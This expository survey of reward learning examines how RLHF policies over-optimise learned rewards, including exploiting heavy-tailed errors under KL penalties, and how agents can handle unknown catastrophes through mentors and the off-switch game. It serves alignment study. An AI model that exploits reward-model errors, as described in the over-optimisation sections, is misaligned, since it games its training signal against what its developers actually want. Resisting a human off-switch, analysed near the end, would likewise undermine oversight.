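Suppose a language model gives ordinary answers 999 times in 1,000 and an odd answer once. Ordinary answers have a true reward of 0.99 and odd ones have a true reward of 0. The learned reward is correct for ordinary answers but gives odd ones 1, so its average error on data sampled from the model is only 0.001. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward gives only odd answers, which raises its average learned reward from about 0.99 to 1 and lowers its average true reward from about 0.99 to 0.

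The same average error would do little harm if it were spread evenly. If the learned reward were off by 0.001 on every answer, picking the answer with the highest learned reward could lose at most 0.002 of true reward. Optimisation makes a concentrated error worse because it favours answers whose learned reward is too high.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows how much worse it can get. The gap between a policy's learned value and its true value is at most

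C × (root-mean-square error on the training data),

where C is the square root of the average, over the data, of (policy's probability / data's probability)². In the example, the ratio is 1,000 for odd answers and 0 for the rest, so C = √(0.001 × 1,000²) ≈ 31.6. The root-mean-square error is √0.001 ≈ 0.0316. Their product is 1, which is exactly the gap.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy. If users keep sending the same prompts, the first factor is 1 and only the shift created by training remains. The bound covers only policies whose answers all had some chance of appearing in the data. For any other policy, C has no finite value.

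### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, ICML 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret if the data cover every state and action. But it also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret.

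In a single-step choice, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that error may be too low to verify. Suppose each option makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is at most ε. The errors on the best option and the chosen option add up to at most ε/p, so the regret is also at most ε/p. If p is 0.001 and ε is 0.00001, the regret is at most 0.01. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A language model has so many possible answers that p is tiny, and no realistic test could establish a low enough error.

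Setting ε to zero separates ambiguity from ordinary error. If the data cover every option, zero error means zero regret. If the data leave an option out, p is 0, and a learned reward with no error on the data can still lead to the worst option. But high regret in the theorem doesn't require ambiguity, because a small error where the data are sparse is enough.

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as RLHF does. The results with and without this penalty are both worst-case results. They show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not how often training would produce one.

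### How much a divergence penalty buys

RLHF usually measures the move away from the starting policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

in units called nats. In the example, giving only odd answers costs log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The table shows how far a policy that maximises the learned reward moves when developers cap the divergence.

| Largest divergence allowed | Share of odd answers | Regret |
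|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 4% | 0.04 |
| 1 nat | 22% | 0.22 |
| 3 nats | 53% | 0.53 |
| 6.9 nats | 100% | 0.99 |

A tight cap works, but it restricts genuine improvements as much as false ones. If the highest-scoring thousandth of a model's answers were in fact better, moving to them would require the same 6.9 nats of divergence.

Developers often use a penalty of α per nat instead of a cap. In the example, the trained policy gives odd answers half the time when α is about 0.0014, and less often when α is larger. If the learned reward overrated the odd answers by 3 instead of 1, α would have to be about 200 times as large to have the same effect. A developer who doesn't know the size of the error can't tell which penalty is strong enough.

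A moderate penalty on divergence from the starting model cannot prevent a policy from exploiting some kinds of reward error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the starting model gives an answer overrated by 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that gives such answers once in 100 times raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer overrated by a million once in 10¹⁸ times, a policy can give it once in 100,000 times and gain the same 10 with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Exploiting more extreme errors requires less divergence for the same gain, so a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence and without being better than the starting model.

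Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to policies of ever higher true quality. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. For one of them, an automated search found a high-scoring but very improbable text. Using it in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models are probably related to quality, which would violate the theorem's assumption. Their results apply whatever the source of the error.

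KL divergence is a weak constraint because it averages only the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that a policy with a limited KL divergence can still make some answers exponentially more likely than the starting model did. The chi-squared divergence is stricter because it averages the ratio itself, minus 1, over the new policy's answers. A policy that gives only odd answers, making them 1,000 times likelier, has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

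*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) recommends the stricter measure because of what it implies about the data a learner needs. A cautious learner, which marks down answers it is uncertain about, needs data that cover one good policy to compete with that policy. An incautious learner may need data that cover every policy it could choose. In the example, the data cover the ordinary answers thoroughly, so a cautious learner would do well, but an incautious one might not.

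Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the same measure. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the starting policy's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, a learned gain of 1.2 guarantees only that the policy is no worse than before.

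The experiments compared penalties in several simulated tasks, including insulin dosing and answering prompts with a language model. The dosing task had a hand-written reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. In the language task, a small reward model served as the learned reward and a larger one as the true reward.

| Training | True reward, insulin dosing (thousands) | True reward, language model |
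|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | Equivalent to the row above |

Without a penalty, both policies became much worse than the ones they started from. In the dosing task, penalising unusual actions was not enough. The policy gave only slightly less insulin each time, but the differences added up until the patients' glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual states as well prevented this. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt, but they would differ for one that carries out long tasks with tools.

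The language results don't show much difference between KL and chi-squared, since the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table also gives results for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer wouldn't know without observing the true reward.

### What happens when language models train on learned rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a reward model needs to stay reliable on the outputs that optimisation will favour. Its accuracy on existing comparisons doesn't show whether it will.

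Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave an early demonstration of this shift. For each of three tasks and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-out test data. On one summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They then used one reward model at a time to pick the best of several answers. Reward models from a different pretraining run rated the chosen answers much lower than the model that picked them did. When a language model was trained against one reward model, the reward models also disagreed more with one another as training went on, especially when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weak.

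An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can cancel errors that its members don't share. Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This is harmless in a single model but would make the median or minimum of several meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues first fixed the constant. They then compared how often the answer picked by each kind of reward model beat an answer from the starting model in the summarisation task.

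| Reward used to pick the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Using an ensemble of reward models did not remove the errors that all its members shared. When a language model was trained for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. In a summarisation task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers.

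These disagreements show that the existing labels didn't determine the reward for the new answers. They don't show true ambiguity, because more labels of the same kind might have been enough. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove accuracy, since all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

How much more data would help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

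√min(K, log M),

where K is the divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. The logarithm appears because finding the best of n answers requires comparisons that involve about n answers, while concentrating on one answer in n costs log n nats. They therefore advise developers to let the divergence grow with log M. By this rule, 3,000 comparisons support about 8 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6, if all of them are relevant to the prompt. A hundred times as much data raises the possible improvement by only about a quarter.

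Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in the results. Their theory assumes that the values of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about other answers, whereas a real reward model generalises. The result concerns only the error from finite data, so with unlimited comparisons the formula puts no limit on the useful divergence.

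Labelling the trained policy's own answers addresses the shift more directly than collecting more labels of the original kind. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward learning and policy training four times. In each round the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a larger reward model simulated the human judgements. After the first round, the true scores of policies more than about 200 nats from the starting model fell below zero. After four rounds, policies at the same distance kept positive scores if each round had restarted from the original model. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor were hard to repair.

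The improvement occurred even when each new reward model used only the latest 1,000 instructions, so it depended on where the labels came from and didn't require more of them at once. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still, so their number also mattered. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. The experiment doesn't show whether finite-data error or ambiguity about answers missing from the earlier data caused the original failure, because fresh labels can reduce both.

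### Ambiguity, scarce data and reward models that are too simple

Over-optimisation can also persist with unlimited data and no harmful ambiguity. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces this to reward models that cannot represent the true reward. Suppose summaries improve with length up to 40 words and then get worse, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. If the starting model mostly writes 20 to 30 words, the reward model learns that longer is better. Unlimited data from the same source would identify the true reward but wouldn't change what the reward model learns, because long summaries are too rare to outweigh the others in the fit.

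Their remedy retrains the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. In one summarisation test, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model. Part of this gain came from a second change, which penalises divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent and the full method raised it to 71.7, so the change accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in those runs.

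The causes of a bad learned reward respond differently to new data.

| Cause | More labels from the same source | Labels on the new policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Help | Help, usually faster |
| Data that leave out some answers (ambiguity) | Don't help | Help |
| A reward model that is too simple | Don't help | Help where the policy is now, perhaps at the expense of accuracy elsewhere |
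| Raters whose judgements differ from what they want | Don't help | Don't help |

A language model gives every possible answer some probability. Unlimited noisy comparisons of its answers, with a correct model of the raters, would therefore determine the reward up to a harmless constant for each prompt. This means that most over-optimisation in these experiments is not ambiguity in the strict sense. In practice, the distinction can make little difference. A divergence of 200 nats is enough to move a policy entirely to a set of answers that the starting model gives about once in 10⁸⁷ samples. No data set of ordinary answers will contain one, so a reward model can judge them only by extrapolating, just as it would if the starting model never gave them.

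An experiment could separate ambiguity from scarce data by removing one kind of answer from the training data. Researchers could treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They would then choose a kind of answer that this model rates poorly and that the starting model gives about once in 1,000 times. One data set would keep these answers at their natural rate, and the other would exclude them. From each data set, they would train reward models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers, with several random seeds. They would then train policies on the learned rewards, with the same divergence cap, and measure the true reward lost. The learned reward models should be as large as the one that defines the true reward, so that they can represent it.

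A sample of 1,000 answers from the complete data set has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the rare kind, while a sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains some. If scarce data were causing the loss, larger samples should reduce it. If a loss remained only with the filtered data, ambiguity would be the cause. If neither data set led to a loss, the reward models would have extrapolated correctly, and the ambiguity would have done no harm. Repeating the test with smaller reward models would show how much loss comes from models that are too simple, since that loss would remain even with the complete data.

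## Unknown values of catastrophes that demonstrators never visit

Some outcomes are missing from demonstrations because people take care to avoid them. Good drivers, for example, don't demonstrate head-on collisions. A wrong reward for such an outcome could do more damage than most other errors, and demonstrations contain almost no information that would correct it.

### What avoidance reveals

Suppose a walker can take a long, safe route worth 8 or a short route with a 0.1 chance of a fall. The short route is worth 10 without a fall and x with one, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1x = 9 + 0.1x. If an optimal walker always takes the long route, this value is at most 8, so x is at most −10. The walker would behave the same way if x were −11 or −1,000,000.

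Skalse and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator acts optimally, the reward in states they never visit could have almost any value, as long as it doesn't make going there attractive. The lever behind the door, discussed earlier, is an example of this.

A handrail now cuts the risk of a fall to 0.01. The short route is then worth 9.9 + 0.01x, which is more than 8 exactly when x is greater than −190.

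| Value of a fall | Short route at a risk of 0.1 | Short route at a risk of 0.01 | Better route at a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 | 9.8 | Short |
| −150 | −6 | 8.4 | Short |
| −250 | −16 | 7.4 | Long |
| −10,000 | −991 | −90.1 | Long |

All four values fit the walker's earlier behaviour, but the best next action depends on which one is true. If the learner settles on −150 and the true value is −250, the machine takes the short route and loses 0.6 per walk on average. If the true value is −10,000, it loses 98.1.

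In principle, a Boltzmann-rational walker's choices would reveal the value of a fall, because the probability of taking the short route depends on it. With β = 1 and a risk of 0.1, the walker takes the short route about 8 times in ten million if a fall is worth −150, and about 4 times in a hundred billion if it is worth −250. A learner would have to watch about 3.6 million walks, all by the long route, to rule out a value of −150 with 95 per cent confidence. The mistakes that would show how bad a disaster is become rarer as the disaster gets worse, and one in ten of those mistakes ends in a fall.

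People's lapses are also unlikely to fit the Boltzmann model at such extremes. Suppose the walker takes the short route out of distraction once in 10,000 walks, no matter how bad a fall would be. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will estimate the value of a fall at about −102, and will then send the machine along the short route once the handrail is up.

### When a ranking is enough

The values −150 and −250 put the three outcomes in the same order, so the machine cannot determine which route to take from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. The same was true of the earlier choice between a certain reward and a gamble. A perfect ranking would be enough if every action had a certain result.

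A ranking can also be enough when the safe option gives up little reward. If the long route were worth 9.95, it would be the better choice at a risk of 0.01 for any fall worth less than 5, so the machine would only need the information that falling is bad to choose correctly. The severity of the fall matters when the safe option gives up more reward and the risk is small enough to be worth considering. Many practical decisions are like this, because a machine that refused every small risk of disaster could not drive a car or prescribe a drug.

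Choices between lotteries supply the missing information. Skalse and colleagues prove that a person's preferences between lotteries over complete paths determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes on unreachable steps. In the example, the walker is indifferent between the two routes when the risk of a fall is 2/(10 − x). This risk is 1.25 per cent if a fall is worth −150 and about 0.77 per cent if it is worth −250, so asking whether the walker would accept a 1 per cent risk distinguishes the two values.

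People answer such questions whenever they accept a small risk of something terrible. If the walker declines the short route when the risk of falling is 2 per cent but takes it when the risk is 1 per cent, a fall must be worth between −190 and −90. This inference assumes that the walker knows the risk. A walker who accepts a 1 per cent risk believing it is 0.1 per cent has shown only that a fall is worth more than −1,990. The method can't be used for disasters that nobody has knowingly risked, because there are no such choices to observe.

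### Saying that disasters are bad

Designers could tell the machine that disasters are bad instead of demonstrating them. This helps most when the demonstrator never had a reason to go near the danger, because then the data doesn't even show avoidance. In the case of the two routes it adds nothing, because the walker's detour already showed that falling is bad. The designers would have to say how bad falling is, in the same units as the time saved by the short route.

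In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) accept that an agent could avoid every bad outcome if people could define them all, but they consider defining them all infeasible in sufficiently complex environments. A general rule such as "never do anything that kills people" covers many disasters that nobody has thought to list. However, the agent still has to recognise that a new plan would break the rule, which is hardest for the most unfamiliar plans.

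Designers can also overlook dangers that were absent when they wrote the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward assigns no sensible value to lava, and the robot drives into lava when it encounters it.

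Their remedy treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, to be interpreted in light of the environment she was thinking of. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β w · φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures her skill as a designer. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is always zero. The weight on lava drops out of the formula, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay exactly where they were before it read the reward.

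Knowing that it is uncertain about lava's value doesn't protect the robot unless it plans accordingly. If lava is equally likely to be worth −5 or 5, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives across it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible rewards and have the robot plan for the worst of them, so it treats lava as −5 and goes round.

They tested this on training maps that were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps that also had about 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot saw each square as a list of 50 numbers, none of which was a lava indicator. The method still helped when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both the method and the robot that took her reward literally did worse when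 her reward relied on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. A general rule against disasters would face the same recognition problem.

The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their method also requires that the reward be linear in the chosen features and that the prior give some probability to a reward close to the true one.

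Worst-case planning needs a reference point too. If one option has zero reward under every candidate reward function, the robot will pick it unless another option is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using average behaviour in the training environment as the reference point, but they expected the right reference point to vary with the situation.

Inverse reward design identifies that the reward for lava is uncertain but does not determine its value, which depends on the prior. If the prior allows values as low as −5, the robot will take a detour that reduces its reward by 4 to avoid one square of lava. If the lowest value allowed is −1, the robot will drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

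### Asking about disasters before they happen

A learner can ask about a disaster without causing one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a system that makes up short sequences of behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It implements, on a small scale, something similar to the ambiguity identification that Soares proposed.

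One example is a runaway train that a driver can divert onto another track. One moral theory favors saving the most lives, while another forbids harming someone by diverting the train. The theories agree in common situations, where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, so labels for these situations cannot distinguish them. It is more useful to ask about a case where the current track has more people but the other is not empty, even though such cases almost never arise.

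ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then searches that model for four kinds of sequence: those on which several learned rewards differ, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the user has already labelled. High-scoring sequences expose behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favours, and low-scoring ones test whether it identifies danger correctly.

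In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, where it rarely met the trap, but during testing it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two methods that used feedback only on behaviour from the training environment recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

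These results show that imagined disasters can provide information that real experience lacks, but the users were programs that knew the true reward and always gave the correct label. People may find strange cases harder to judge. In the trap task, the system had to propose states that the agent could not reach from its training position, but in a car-racing game, sequences that obeyed the learned model of the game worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that unrealistic images can be hard for a user to interpret.

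The model of the environment also needs training data. Reddy and colleagues trained it on random behaviour, which may enter unsafe states, though they suggest that safe demonstrations and records of past failures could replace some of it. The system cannot request feedback on a kind of disaster that its model doesn't cover.

ReQueST also assumes a value for how bad the catastrophe is, which the walker's behaviour did not determine. The designers assign a reward to each label in advance, so "unsafe" might count as −100 or −200. In the two-route example, a machine that uses −100 takes the short route after the handrail goes up, but one that uses −200 does not. Reddy and colleagues say that the method could learn numerical rewards instead. The natural way to obtain them would be to ask people about gambles, provided that they can answer consistently about very small chances.

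### Evidence in the state of the world

People also leave traces of what they want in the places where they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends across a room to a door, without mentioning the vase in between. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. She would probably have broken it if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that she cares.

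Their algorithm looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely, given that Alice is a maximum causal entropy agent. It adds up the probabilities of all the past paths that could have led to that state:

P(state now | reward) = Σ P(past path ending in this state | reward).

Shah and colleagues compared the resulting robot with one that followed its instructions literally and one that also avoided making other states unreachable.

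| Task | Literal instructions | Penalty for closing off other states | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction to pick them | Doesn't pick them | Doesn't pick them | Picks them |
| Toy train that needs a new battery, with no instruction to replace it | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
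| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The penalty prevents harmful changes but also useful ones, such as using up a battery to keep the train running. Inferring preferences from the state of the room distinguishes the two in every row but the last. There, Alice's route went nowhere near the second vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and walked through it on the way to its goal.

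That failure matters more for catastrophes than the successes do. An intact vase is evidence that Alice cared about it only if carelessness would probably have broken it. Similarly, the absence of disasters that people have never been able to cause is not evidence that people want to avoid them. A machine with new abilities might be able to cause such disasters, which puts it in the same position as the robot whose route differs from Alice's.

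The failure arose when the robot knew where Alice had started. With no information about her starting point, the algorithm also includes paths that would have led through the vase, so the unbroken vase counts as evidence of her preferences. Some of that evidence would be spurious, since Alice may never have been near the vase.

Even where the method works, it mainly shows that Alice preferred walking round the vase to breaking it. If the detour took one extra step, the vase is probably worth more than one step to her, but the detour doesn't show how much more.

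Shah and colleagues gave the robot the room's dynamics and a list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and reproduced particular skills of simulated robots from a single state. These experiments tested whether the method could recover a skill that was in use at the time, but not whether it could discover a danger that nobody went near.

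### Relying on someone who avoids the danger

An agent may not need to know the value of a catastrophe if it can defer to someone who avoids it. Cohen and Hutter design an agent that is uncertain how the world works and can defer any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent collects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It usually defers when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, and always defers when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

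Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened. For any world, one can construct a twin that behaves identically until some event occurs and then gives zero reward for ever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can rule out the twin. If the agent's set of models includes it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

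1 − (1 − b) / (cw),

where b is the share of belief that the agent's models must cover, w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the twin relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires b to be 99.99999 per cent. A long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w and so relax this requirement.

The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe, recognise it or assign it a value. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

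The agent is safe because it treats every unprecedented event as worthless. If sufficiently pessimistic, it would refuse to cure a disease for the first time, or to cause a new one, unless the mentor acted first. In the two-route example, it would avoid the short route until the mentor had used it, however strong the handrail. If a fall is worth −150, avoiding the short route lowers the value of each walk by 0.4. The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models, and the results on its performance hold only as time goes to infinity.

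*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives guarantees for finite horizons under stronger assumptions. It begins with two possible worlds. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 each time and action B leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

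Kosoy breaks the symmetry by adding an adviser, who is assumed never to enter a trap and to take an optimal action at least some small fraction ε of the time. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, if any hypothesis that is still plausible implies that the adviser would never take that action, the agent lets the adviser choose instead. The agent therefore judges safety by what the adviser is willing to do and doesn't need to estimate how bad the trap is.

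The average regret per step shrinks inversely with the fourth root of the horizon, and the number of delegations grows with the fourth root. A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore requires about ten times as many delegations. But the guarantee weakens quickly with more hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, and ignoring an unspecified constant, it is uninformative until the horizon reaches about 90 trillion steps. The theorem also assumes that the reward is known and only the dynamics and the adviser's policy are unknown, so the machine learns which actions lead to traps but doesn't learn what people value.

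Later work shows that much depends on how predictable the mentor is. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs together. A 99.9 per cent chance per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the regret can fall towards zero.

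*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from Kosoy's finite list of states to environments with infinitely many states, some of them impossible to leave. That makes it the most encouraging result of its kind. The agent earns high reward and asks for help less and less often, because it can apply what it learns from the mentor to similar states.

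All these guarantees rely on a person or policy that can be trusted near a catastrophe, instead of on knowing the catastrophe's value. That is reasonable for a surgical robot with an experienced surgeon at hand. The guarantees offer much less when the machine's plans are so new that the mentor doesn't know which steps are dangerous, because the mentor may then lead the machine into the catastrophe.

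## Whether an AI that stays uncertain about the reward can act safely

An agent needs a reason to hand dangerous decisions to a trusted mentor, and Stuart Russell has proposed that the reason should be the agent's own uncertainty. In his scheme, the machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about those preferences. Such a machine would keep a probability for each reward in the feasible set instead of picking one to maximise. It would accept correction because a person who objects probably has information it lacks.

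### A game with one shared reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized the idea as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the person. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it aims to get the person coffee rather than to have coffee itself, because its payoff is the person's reward.

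The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. Starting from a uniform prior, the robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5, act as if θ were 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

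Some of the ambiguity in ordinary demonstrations therefore arises because the demonstrator isn't trying to remove it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations chosen to teach led to lower regret than expert demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the person to be moderately rational. If it expected near-perfect choices, many rewards explained the same path, and if it expected random choices, it learned nothing.

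Once the person stops giving information, the robot's best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ under its current beliefs. Any remaining ambiguity affects its actions only through this average.

### When waiting for permission pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes whether a robot that is uncertain about the reward would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Acting gives the person a reward of U, which she knows but the robot doesn't, and being off gives 0.

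A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the robot's better option without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose a machine can book a holiday that it estimates has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −30. Booking at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 on average. Waiting for the user's approval is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because she blocks the booking when it is bad.

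The advantage of waiting shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 12e, which is more than 6 only if e is below a quarter. If the machine is 99 per cent sure that the booking is good, it should wait only if she errs less than about 3 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

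Let p be the probability that the person allows the action, which may depend on U. If the action looks good on average, their formula for the gain from waiting can be rewritten as

Cov(p, U) − (1 − E[p]) E[U].

The covariance measures how closely the human's permission follows U, the action's true value. The other term is what the machine would lose if she blocked actions at random. Uncertainty about U makes waiting worthwhile only if her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the covariance would be zero and the machine would do better not to wait for her decision.

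Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the robot's incentive to defer to the person by assuming that its belief about U is normally distributed and that the person makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. In this general solution, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

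Designers can't secure deference simply by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Odds that never move

Keeping probabilities over rewards does not remove ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, after data D,

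P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

Two rewards that fit the data equally well give the data the same probability, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the machine initially considered R₁ nine times as likely as R₂, it will still do so after unlimited data. By contrast, if R₂ made each observation just 1 per cent more probable than R₁ did, a thousand observations would multiply the odds in favour of R₂ by about 21,000.

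*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that assumes a person acts nearly optimally and isn't trying to teach. The paper shows that if every action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for a rival goal, then after the robot sees one such action, the probability it assigns to the true goal stays below 1, however rational the person is.

The robot's belief in the true goal can still rise. Suppose it starts out giving the true goal and a rival 50 per cent each. The true goal has one best action, while the rival has two, and a person pursuing the rival would choose between them at random. Seeing the person take the action that both goals share raises the robot's belief in the true goal to two thirds. Ten such observations in a row would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. If both goals have exactly the same best actions in every situation the robot observes,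 its belief stays at 50 per cent.

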